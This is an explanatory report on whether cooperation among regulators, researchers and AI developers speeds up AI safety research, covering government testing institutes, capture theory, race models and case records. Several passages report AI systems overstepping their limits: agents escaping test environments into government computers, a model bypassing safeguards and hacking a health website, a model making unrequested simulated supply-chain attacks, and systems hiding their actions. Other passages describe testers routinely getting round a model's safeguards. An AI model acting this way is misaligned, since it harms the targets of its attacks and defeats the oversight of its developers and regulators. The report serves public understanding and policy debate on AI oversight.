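# Collaboration between regulators, researchers and industry in AI safety research

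## What regulators, researchers and developers each bring to AI safety research

AI safety research studies how to find, measure and prevent harm from AI systems. It includes alignment (making systems act as their makers intend), testing models for dangerous abilities, and designing safeguards such as filters that block requests for help with weapons. Developers, the companies that train and release AI models, do much of this research. Scientists in universities and non-profit organisations also do some of it, as do public bodies, only a few of which have legal power over developers.

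In 2023, governments began to set up institutes that test AI models together with the companies that make them. Since then, it has been a practical question whether close cooperation between regulators, researchers and developers speeds up safety research, and the question became more pressing in 2026. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), described AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) breaking out of test environments and getting into government computers. Lawmakers in London and Washington now have proposals before them to replace voluntary cooperation with legal duties.

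### What each party has and what it lacks

Developers hold the models, the computing power to train and rerun them, and the records of what people ask the systems to do and what the systems do in response. Anyone studying whether a safeguard fails in ordinary use, or when in training a fault appeared, eventually needs models or data that a developer holds. When people use a model through the developer's own service, only the developer can deploy a fix.

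Developers lack a way to make outsiders believe their results. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), observed that most tests of the most advanced models took place inside the leading companies, without a common standard or any way for outsiders to verify them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, developers told the Commons committee three years later that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its own system meets it. Developers also lack the classified knowledge needed to test whether a model would really help someone build a biological weapon, which is why the department argued that only governments can run some national security tests.

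A regulator is a public body with a public mandate and the legal power to set or enforce rules. The European Union's AI Office, for example, can demand documents from the developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. In the United States, developers' duties so far come from state law. *United States* (2026), by the lawyer Jonathan Tam, explains that California has required large developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027.

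Regulators can have legal power without understanding the technology. The Tony Blair Institute, in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, found that many British regulators lack resources and technical AI expertise, and that some also lack the powers they need. Computer Weekly quoted Greg Clark, as chair of an earlier Commons science and technology committee, as worrying that regulators have too little money compared with the major developers. The UK has no dedicated legal framework for frontier models, meaning the most capable ones.

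Independent researchers bring expertise and the freedom to publish, including results that companies or ministers may not welcome. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist joining the University of California, Berkeley, gave an example of that expertise in the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Testers used to ask an AI agent to book a flight and then check whether the booking was right. An agent can pass that check despite making a serious mistake along the way, so testers have to read every step it took. Anyone can adopt this method, but applying it to an unreleased model requires access to the model and a full log of its steps, both of which the developer controls. The Associated Press noted that companies can also limit outside evaluators' access or stop using them.

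### Regulators and government testing institutes

The best-known public bodies in this field are state research institutes, not regulators, and they test AI models mostly by agreement with the developers. The British one came first. The government set up a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023 and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park. In February 2025 ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) to mark a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and in July 2026 they moved it into the prime minister's department.

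The United States founded its own AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026.

The British institute's founding paper stated that it would not regulate, certify any system as safe or bear responsibility for a company's decision to release a model, and that it would exchange information through voluntary channels. It has an unusually mixed staff of roughly 100, with backgrounds in intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The American centre also relies on voluntary cooperation.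 NIST, on its page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's main point of contact in the federal government and gives it the task of making voluntary agreements with developers. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, says that the centre has some of the best technical staff in Washington, but that neither the companies nor the rest of the government have any legal obligation to listen to them.

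In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls, which were written for other purposes, to force Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that officials lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. CAISI, the department's own technical body, seems to have tested one of the models days before the suspension, but according to Transformer its evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

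The other episode involved the British institute, AISI. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that in September the White House reportedly asked developers to hold back new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. It had no legal power to insist on access in the meantime.

### How collaboration could speed the research up

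People who expect closer contact to help have three mechanisms in mind.

Collaboration would let governments see deployment problems, the faults and harms that appear when a system is in use, whether inside the company or among customers. The developer usually sees these first. If a public body hears of them soon afterwards, it can warn others and direct researchers to the faults that occur in practice, which may differ from the ones they had imagined. In September 2026, for instance, it emerged that an OpenAI model had bypassed safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics, as AFP recalled in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* (2026). The fault appeared during training, when outside testers would not normally have access to the model, and the damaged system belonged to a government.

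Collaboration would expose developers to research they did not do themselves. The AI Security Institute employs specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to trick AI models. They look for weaknesses in Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards and report them to the companies. The institute says in *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* that this work is meant to inform governments about the risks and help developers strengthen their systems. The hope is that a company's own staff learn methods of attack and defence that they would otherwise have found late or not at all.

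Both kinds of contact need people and computers that no customer pays for, which steady public funding can cover. Working relationships between a testing team and a company take time to build, and a lapse in funding can end them quickly. In October 2026 the British government promised a further £120 million for AISI, though the announcement doesn't show that the money will speed anything up.

### What "faster" could mean

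Claims about the pace of safety research often leave the measure unstated. At least four are in play:

- More results: the number of papers, test methods or completed evaluations in a given period.
- A shorter time from the discovery of a problem to a fix in use.
- Wider adoption: how many developers use a safeguard or a test once somebody has invented it.
- Safety keeping up with capability: whether the ability to find and prevent harm grows at least as fast as the ability of the models to cause it.

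Measures of safety research can disagree, and sometimes even a single measure depends on who is counting. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. Transformer reported that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments, though testing continued. A count of published assessments would therefore show research stopping that summer, while a count of evaluations might show no change, and neither would show whether any developer had fixed anything.

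Repairing flaws quickly can also work against adoption. Suppose that a testing team finds a way around one company's safeguards and tells only that company, which fixes the flaw within a week. The repair is fast, but if the same trick works on four competitors' models and confidentiality keeps them from hearing of it, the field has learned very little. Publishing the trick immediately would alert all five companies, but also anyone who wanted to use it before the slower companies had responded. Adoption can also spread without any repairs. Several national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect, AISI's free testing software, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. This makes testing cheaper but does not show what developers do with the results.

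The comparison with capability is the hardest of the four criteria to satisfy, because it is relative. In 2023 the British department wrote that the ability to build powerful systems was growing faster than the ability to make them safe, and in November 2026 the Commons committee concluded practically the same. Both are judgements, without measurements that would let anyone compare the two dates. Still, the years between brought new institutes, testing agreements and dozens of evaluations, so it is quite possible for safety research to speed up by the other three criteria without narrowing the gap with capability. A draft American bill, the SAFE AI Act, would let officials limit how fast the capabilities of frontier models may grow. If that worked, safety could catch up without the research going any faster.

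### Three positions on how close the parties should be

Supporters of close partnership argue that the people who test a model should work alongside those who can fix it. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told Computer Weekly that the aim was to work directly with developers to "find vulnerabilities and fix them before they are widely used". NIST argues that its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI support information sharing and lead to voluntary product improvements. Developers frequently provide versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can see what the underlying system can do, and the agreements are flexible enough to adapt quickly as the technology changes. Supporters believe that trust gives government this access, and that it learns more by cooperating with developers than it would by inspecting them.

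Those who favour arm's-length independence care most about whether the public can believe the findings. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that letting companies police their own models weakens independent checks on systems that can do harm, and that officials should explain such consequential decisions in public. He and other critics want distance from politicians as well as from companies. When CAISSI staff began reporting informally to a White House office in the autumn of 2026, some critics feared that the centre might alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. Others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said that nonpartisan or bipartisan experts should shape policy in whatever way best serves the public.

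The third position is that access should not depend on anyone's goodwill. In AISI's first year, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) called for statutory powers to replace AISI's voluntary approach. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups told the US Senate in September that companies decide how far voluntary commitments go, and that audits must be both mandatory and independent. The Commons committee concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the government's assessment of a model differs from the company's. It wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and prohibit a release. AISI would continue to supply the technical evidence.

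Requiring developers to admit outsiders doesn't determine how closely those outsiders work with them, so the third position can combine with either of the others. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills before Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before any internal or external use. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release but leave the verification to independent organisations, as would Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three had become law by early December 2026.

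### What kinds of evidence exist

The evidence on whether contact between regulators, researchers and developers speeds up safety research includes theoretical arguments about incentives and learning, and records of cases in which institutes or outside evaluators worked with a developer. Incident reports and supervised trials of products show what comes to light once AI is in use. Publication records and interviews show how research reaches companies. Economists have studied public research funding through natural experiments, which compare groups that differ because of chance or an arbitrary rule. Aviation, nuclear power and medicines offer decades of experience with regulators who work closely with an industry.

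Records of these collaborations are incomplete, partly because the participants decide what to disclose. NIST's consortium on AI measurement, which it has run since 2024, grew to about 280 member organisations and is one of the larger collaborations of this sort. FedScoop reported in *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* (2026) that NIST has not published any record of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

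None of this evidence comes from a controlled trial of collaboration in AI safety. Such a trial would randomly assign some developers to work closely with government and others to have little contact with it, then compare how quickly each group found and fixed problems. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and they hire one another's staff and read one another's papers, so even in a well-run trial it would be hard to separate the effect of government contact from other differences between the companies.

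## Theoretical arguments on whether closer contact speeds safety research

No trial has tested whether closer contact speeds safety research, so the case for or against it relies heavily on theory. Economists, lawyers and political scientists developed most of that theory for other industries, and it includes good arguments on both sides.

### What developers know and regulators don't

Developers know more about their models than any public body does, and they don't always have a reason to share what they know. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) bases its advice for regulating frontier AI partly on this imbalance. It assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that their incentives differ from the public interest, and that regulators have limited expertise and access to information.

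Regular contact is meant to help people outside a company learn of a fault early. Researchers can then ask for the logs they need, and the regulator knows what to ask other companies.

Contact should also help the regulator write better rules. Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start with broad principles, such as requiring frontier systems to be safe and secure, and move towards specific rules as knowledge grows. Detailed rules can quickly go out of date. In the meantime, regulators and third parties would closely monitor how developers comply, because a regulator can judge whether a company's practice is adequate before it could prescribe that practice itself.

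Informal contact still lets the developer choose what to mention, and the developer has most reason to keep quiet about a fault that might delay a profitable release. A legal duty to disclose removes that choice, but only for the kinds of information that lawmakers thought to list. An engineer who has seen an odd result she can't explain might mention it to a researcher she trusts, but probably wouldn't put it in a statutory filing. Legal duties and informal contact therefore bring out somewhat different information.

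### Why outside research is hard to use

An organisation gains little from hearing about a finding it can't understand. Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal (1990) used the term "absorptive capacity" for the ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it. They argued that this ability depends largely on what an organisation already knows, so a company's own research not only produces results but also gives it people who can follow what others are doing.

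A developer with a team that already studies how to trick models can try a new attack from a university paper within days, while a developer without such a team may never notice the paper. Even the first developer benefits from personal contact with the researchers, because papers tend to leave out the failed attempts and the small settings that make a method work. Governments also need in-house expertise, since a full log of an AI agent's steps is of no use to an office where nobody can interpret it.

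Closer contact should therefore help most where both sides already employ good safety researchers, and least with developers that have neglected safety, whose habits governments would most like to change.

### Research that benefits everyone and that nobody pays for

Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) explained why private companies spend too little on some kinds of research. A company pays the whole cost of a discovery but gets only part of the benefit, because others can use the result too. Arrow added that knowledge is hard to sell, because buyers can't judge what a discovery is worth until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it.

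In an invented example, a reliable test for deceptive behaviour costs £10 million to build and would be worth £6 million to each of five developers. Any developer that paid for it alone would lose £4 million, so none does. If all five split the bill equally, each would pay £2 million and gain £4 million after costs.

Each would gain even more by staying out while the other four paid. Those four would then pay £2.5 million each and gain a net £3.5 million each, while the fifth would gain the full £6 million. If all five wait for the others to pay, the test won't be built.

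That outcome is avoidable. Two developers could split the cost at £5 million each and still gain £1 million, and neither would want to pull out if it knew that the project would then collapse. They need a way to commit themselves and to find out who else will contribute. A government could bring them together, charge all five a levy or pay the £10 million itself. Economists have had to measure whether public money adds to private research or replaces it.

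A developer needs safety researchers of its own to make use of the shared test, and this need for absorptive capacity (the ability to use outside research) weakens the temptation to stay out. Even so, Nelson and Arrow's argument mainly supports joint funding. It doesn't justify having government testers work alongside a company's engineers, because a public grant to a university that publishes everything would address the same problem just as well.

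### How contact could save eight months, and how it could save none

A timeline, again with invented figures, illustrates the case for speed. A problem appears inside a company and takes 4 months to reach the researchers who could work on it. They need 6 months to solve it, and developers take another 8 to adopt the solution, for a total of 18 months. Close contact cuts the first step to 1 month, because the company tells the researchers directly, and the last step to 3, because the company's engineers have followed the work and know how to fit it into their product. The total falls to 10 months, although the research still takes 6.

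Legal work could use up those eight months. If the company needs three months to clear the release of its logs, and five more to settle who owns the solution and who is liable if it fails, the total is 18 months again. Competition law can add to the delay when several rivals take part. Agreements signed in advance would avoid much of this, so contact would probably save more time in a long partnership than in a one-off exchange.

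A shortage of researchers can also cancel the gain. Suppose the only team able to solve the problem is fully booked. A problem that arrives 3 months earlier waits 3 months longer, and the team still completes two problems a year. The 5 months saved on adoption remain only if someone else can help the developer install the solution. If the same team must help, the developer has to wait, and the whole saving may disappear. Meetings and security checks also take up researchers' time, so close contact could even reduce the number of problems they solve.

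### How cooperation can turn into capture

Regulatory capture is the state in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, explain why it's so hard to have close cooperation without the risk of capture. They start from a game that the political scientist John Scholz devised about a factory's sulphur emissions:

| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
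|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed, firm pays $2 million | 125 tons removed, firm pays $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, firm pays $1 million | 75 tons removed, firm pays $3 million |

In a single encounter, the firm saves money by evading and the agency removes more sulphur by being strict, whatever the other does. They end up with 75 tons removed at a cost of $3 million, though both would prefer 100 tons at $2 million. If they expect to meet many times, they can do better by playing tit for tat, in which each cooperates as long as the other does and retaliates when the other stops.

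Repeated contact therefore makes cooperation possible, but it also gives each side time to learn what the other will tolerate. Ayres and Braithwaite draw on an earlier study by Grabosky and Braithwaite of 96 Australian regulatory agencies, which found that agencies were less inclined to prosecute when they oversaw few companies in a single industry, when the same inspectors kept meeting the same firms, and when many inspectors had worked in the industry. This could be a sign of successful cooperation or of capture. Agencies often rotate their staff to prevent corruption, but rotation also breaks up good working relationships.

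Frontier AI meets these conditions rather well, because it has few companies and a small pool of experts who move between them and government. But tit for tat works because the agency can punish, and the government testing institutes have no power to fine anyone or stop a release. A developer risks little by withholding something from an institute, and an institute that publicly criticises the developer may lose access to its next model.

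Ayres and Braithwaite describe capture as a matter of degree, with a captured regulator giving weight α to the company's interests and 1 − α to its original aims. Suppose each side scores 4 for taking advantage of a cooperative partner, 3 when both cooperate, 2 when neither does, and 1 for being taken advantage of. An independent regulator that catches a company cheating scores 2 if it punishes the company and 1 if it lets the cheating pass, so it prefers to punish. For a partly captured regulator, letting it pass is worth 4α + (1 − α), or 1 + 3α. Once α exceeds one third, this is more than the 2 it gets from punishing, and the regulator stops punishing.

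However, some sympathy for the company can be useful. A regulator that cares about companies' costs is less likely to impose pointless demands on a company that has behaved well. Ayres and Braithwaite call this "efficient capture". Sympathy does damage when it continues after the company has cheated.

### Tripartism and the need for an independent third party

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is tripartism, which brings a public interest group into the relationship between regulator and company. The group gets all the information that the regulator has, takes part in their negotiations, and has the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. Their simplest example is a trade union's safety representative, who walks round the factory with the inspector, receives the inspection report and can start enforcement action if the inspector fails to.

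A company that wants lenient treatment then has to win over the group as well. If four groups hold these rights and each costs as much to win over as the regulator, capture costs five times as much, while the benefit to the company stays the same. Some activists can't be won over. A group may still become lenient, so Ayres and Braithwaite want rival groups to be able to replace it. This requires the information to circulate widely enough for the rivals to notice the leniency.

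Such a group could also be too hostile, and spoil useful cooperation for the sake of a public fight. Ayres and Braithwaite reply that groups often behave like this because they are shut out. A group without information can't tell a cooperative company from a cheating one, and it wins its supporters' approval with gestures because it has no results to show them. This is plausible, but their evidence was thin. Scholz found that workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states was less effective where workers were more involved. But he measured involvement by the number of complaints, which poor enforcement may itself have caused.

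*Self‐interest and responsive regulation*, an article critical of the book, argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence, and doubts that their proposals would make regulation serve the public better. In *Tripartism* (1991), an article version of their argument, Ayres and Braithwaite called the case "purely theoretical" and asked others to find out where it holds in practice.

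Outside AI researchers could have enough information to serve as the third party. Those whom a developer admits to its offices or pays for an assessment may see as much as a regulator would, perhaps more. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee, can read internal discussions that no official would think to request.

They do much worse on the other conditions. An invitation from the developer gives them no right to attend its negotiations with government and no standing to enforce the law. If the developer can end the arrangement, the hope of being invited back works much like a bribe, even if nobody intends it as one. Confidentiality agreements make it harder for rival groups to discover that an evaluator has become too lenient. Researchers in this position can still find faults and help fix them quickly, but they can't be relied on to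 deter capture.

Being paid need not disqualify a third party from acting as a watchdog. Ayres and Braithwaite accept third parties with their own interests, and suggest that car rental firms could monitor compliance with car quality rules because bad cars harm their business. By the same reasoning, insurers or hospitals that depend on AI systems might make good watchdogs if they had the expertise. It matters whether the third party's interests favour compliance and who can dismiss it. Researchers with public funding, a legal right of access and freedom to publish would come much closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's model, though they would still need a right to start enforcement.

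### Regulatory markets as a rival design

Clark and Hadfield (2020), who both had ties to OpenAI at the time, proposed a different arrangement in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*. Governments would set the outcomes they want, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, but could choose which one and switch between them. The regulators would devise their own methods and could demand data, order audits and impose fines. Governments would test whether the regulators achieved the required outcomes and could suspend or revoke their licences.

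Clark and Hadfield argue that a market for private regulation would speed up safety research by drawing money and engineers into it. They note that the US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion in total in 2017, while Google's parent company spent $16.5 billion on research and development. Under their scheme, a safety team could leave an AI company, set up as a private regulator and sell its methods to the whole industry. Companies might also agree by contract to give a private firm data that they would refuse to give a government.

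Clark and Hadfield admit that private regulators might help their customers cheat. They rely on licensing and competition to prevent this, but concede that competition is hard to sustain when only two or three companies develop a given kind of AI. This is a serious problem at the frontier, where a private regulator might have only two customers and so a strong reason not to displease either. One attraction of the scheme is that a government would oversee perhaps 5 or 10 regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but there are so few frontier developers that the regulators might outnumber them.

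The scheme also depends on outcomes that a government can measure. Officials can count car accidents, but there is no agreed measure yet of how likely a frontier model is to escape its developer's control. A government therefore couldn't easily tell a good private regulator from a merely cheap one. For now the design looks better suited to ordinary uses of AI than to the most capable models. Two of the bills before Congress, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, face a similar difficulty because they would leave verification to independent organisations.

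### When knowing a rival's progress raises the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of competition between AI developers that casts doubt on the idea that more information is always better. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster.

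Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses a safety level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Lowering safety makes a team more likely to win, but it also adds risk in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and the two effects balance at this level. If every team's capability is known to all, the leading team only has to stay ahead of the runner-up. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, again up to 1, so its safety level is very low in a close race. If each team knows only its own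 capability, weaker teams take bigger risks.

Their formulas give these probabilities of disaster for three sets of values:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but more information does not always make things worse. When enmity is low and capability matters little, as in the last row, full openness can be safer than private knowledge.

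A government institute that tests unreleased AI models from several developers learns how far each has got, which is the dangerous information in this theoretical model. If the institute publishes the scores or its staff disclose them, the leading developer finds out how close the runner-up is.

But contact may also reduce enmity. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce it, and note that secrecy can hinder trust. The two teams in the first row, each of which knows only its own capability, face a 33% risk of disaster. If contact reveals everything and leaves their enmity unchanged, the risk rises to 42%. If it also halves their enmity, the risk falls to 23%. In the model, contact can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how much goodwill it creates.

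The model has a single finish line and a single winner, and no regulator that could set a minimum level of safety. Precautions always slow developers down in the model, so it leaves out research that would reduce that delay. It is mostly relevant to whether developers would use the safety methods they have, and much less to how fast researchers find new ones.

### Which safety research competitors can share

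More than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025 to agree on priorities for AI safety research. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several government institutes. The resulting *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) identifies "areas of mutual interest", which are research and information that developers would benefit from sharing even with competitors. Song and colleagues compare this with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on safety information and standards. They argue that an accident or a malicious user hurts the whole industry, while some safety advances give a company hardly any competitive edge.

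Their candidates include ways to verify claims about AI systems, standards for managing risk, some risk evaluations, and risk thresholds, the levels of danger at which a developer must take specific action. Thresholds are a good example because a company can publish the point at which it would stop without revealing how close its newest model has come. Evaluations are harder because competitors can share a test for hacking ability, but each company's score reveals its progress, which, under the race model, companies have reasons to keep private. A government institute could help by distributing the tests and keeping the scores confidential, although confidentiality makes it harder for anyone to notice if the institute has been captured.

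Song and colleagues also want secure facilities where outsiders can test a model thoroughly without being able to steal it. These could shorten the legal clearance that cancelled the gain in the timeline above. Someone would still have to pay for them, and because they would benefit every developer, each would prefer that the others pay.

### What theory cannot settle

These arguments cannot establish how many months a problem takes to reach researchers, how much contact reduces hostility between developers, or how much weight a particular institute gives to a company's interests. The legal scholar Reiss (2012) called it "an empirical question" when close relationships between industry and regulators serve the public and when they harm it.

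Frequent meetings and friendly relations are consistent with both successful cooperation and capture, so cases in which the two sides' interests clash are better evidence. It would help to know what an institute did after it found a serious fault shortly before a planned release, how long the developer took to fix that fault, and whether outside researchers kept their access after publishing something unwelcome.

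## Case records of government institutes testing models with developers

Few public cases show how an institute and a developer dealt with a serious fault shortly before release. Most of what outsiders know comes from accounts by the institutes and developers and from what officials tell journalists.

### How a joint test works

Every joint test requires an agreement between the institute and the developer. Britain got its first in May 2023, when the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic visited Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, in Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), all three agreed to let a government team test their latest models before release. Sunak announced the deal as "early or priority access" before his staff had worked out what that meant. The American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August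 2024 and, as in Britain, no law required the companies to agree.

The two sides then have to settle how much access the testers will get. British officials first asked for the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which would have let them examine its inner workings. The companies refused to hand over their most valuable property, partly because other governments would then have asked for the same. Officials dropped the request once they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface. But this meant testing on the companies' computers, where staff could watch, and some researchers worried that a company might then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour. As a compromise, the companies agreed not to log the tests or ask individual testers who they were. The testers agreed not to type classified information into the models. The developer also decides whether to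 grant further access, such as to a version of the model without its safeguards.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has most control over the tests themselves. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI compares models with PhD-level experts at planning laboratory work in chemistry and biology. It also measures how well models complete tasks on their own, such as simplified versions of AI research or of copying themselves to other computers. When testers can't use secret information, they use substitutes. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that a model able to give detailed advice on a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. He also said the science was not yet strong enough for tests to rule out every risk.

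The institute reports its findings privately to the developer, which decides whether to fix anything and whether to delay the release. Publication is also optional. In January 2025, AISI often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property. Outsiders therefore see least of how problems are fixed and how findings reach other developers, the two steps that matter most for the speed of research.

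Some of the AI Security Institute's (AISI's) research needs no agreement with developers. In April 2026 AISI described running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a closed test environment on its own research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its operators and a timeline of some of AISI's research. AISI has also tested the hacking ability of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months before them. AISI could continue this work even if every developer ended its agreement, but only on systems that were already public.

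### What the tests found and what developers changed

By January 2025, AISI had tested 16 models, including at least three frontier models before their release. Two people with knowledge of the matter told TIME that the test of one of these, Google's Gemini Ultra, found no significant new risks. AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested a version of Anthropic's Claude. It performed better on software engineering tasks that might help speed up AI research than any model they had tested before, and testers could "routinely" get round its safeguards. TIME judged that AISI had yet to prove that its tests made AI systems safer.

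Two company accounts from September 2025 describe repairs in more detail. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, OpenAI discusses tests of ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a person's behalf. CAISI found two new security flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI reported that it fixed them within one business day. AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and OpenAI gave it unreleased versions of the safeguards and models with some protections removed. AISI submitted more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes and further training of its automated filters.

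Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a longer exchange. Both institutes tested successive versions of the filters that protect Claude, some before deployment. One weakness was so general that Anthropic restructured its safeguards rather than block a single attack. The company concluded that testers with sustained access find more complex faults than those who test only once. This fits the theoretical argument that contact saves more time in a long partnership.

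Companies are unlikely to publish cases in which they ignored a warning, so these accounts probably make the arrangement look better than it is. They show that a government team can find a serious flaw that a developer has missed and get it fixed quickly, but not how often this happens, which would require a count of everything the institutes reported and every repair that followed. It is also unclear how much the partnership sped up the repairs. A company might have fixed a flaw this serious within a day no matter who reported it, in which case CAISI's contribution was to find it.

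Researchers could make a better comparison if the institutes recorded when they reported each flaw and when the company fixed it. Researchers could then match these flaws with similarly serious ones that independent security researchers had reported to the same company, and see which the company fixed sooner.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) and Google DeepMind have extended their collaboration from testing into research through what AISI calls a research memorandum of understanding. When Google DeepMind announced the agreement in December 2025, it promised to share models, data and ideas with AISI and to publish joint work. The subjects include how to monitor the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers, and how AI systems affect their users emotionally. If the partners keep to the plan, they could shorten the research itself as well as the time before and after it. But the memorandum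 sets out only intentions, and whether it sped anything up can be judged only from the joint work.

AISI evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and found a marked improvement on multi-step simulated cyberattacks. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* (2026) cites AISI's finding that such models were substantially more capable of attack than any it had tested before. By 16 April 2026 ministers had written to business leaders about the danger. Supporters of collaboration hope that testing will alert governments to problems early in this way. However, the letter also followed a public announcement of what the new models could do, so the government might have sent it without AISI's help.

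AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release at the start of September 2026. The Next Web reported the results on 28 September in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were all simulated and involved tampering with software that others rely on.

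The Astra test comes closest to settling the argument, because AISI found a serious tendency in a model that was about to go on sale. Yet it does not show whether the finding changed anything. The figures describe the underlying model, while customers get a version with the filters on. Other developers and researchers learned of the result more than three weeks after the release began. In September, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* quoted a Cabinet Office spokesperson as saying that AISI had tested Astra "only last week". If that was literally true, OpenAI had at most a few days to act on the results before release.

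News reports often assume that findings lead to repairs. Eastern Eye wrote in August 2026 that AISI had caught AI systems attempting cyberattacks, creating fake identities and hiding their actions without being instructed to. It said these findings were helping developers strengthen their safety measures. That may well be true, but the claim can't be checked without knowing a specific fault and how it was repaired.

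### DualChem as a measure of pace

In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI systems, published DualChem, a benchmark it had developed with CAISSI. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing AI models. The two had announced their partnership in February 2025, about 20 months before this first benchmark.

According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the DualChem benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier tests mostly used openly harmful requests, whereas DualChem's questions are realistic and their answers could serve a good or a bad purpose. The benchmark measures both how much a model helps and how well it judges the danger.

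Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best reached around 67%. Their judgement of how dangerous a question was often differed from the experts'. They also answered most of the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous. The researchers had expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern. These results give developers a specific fault to work on, which a score for chemical knowledge alone would not.

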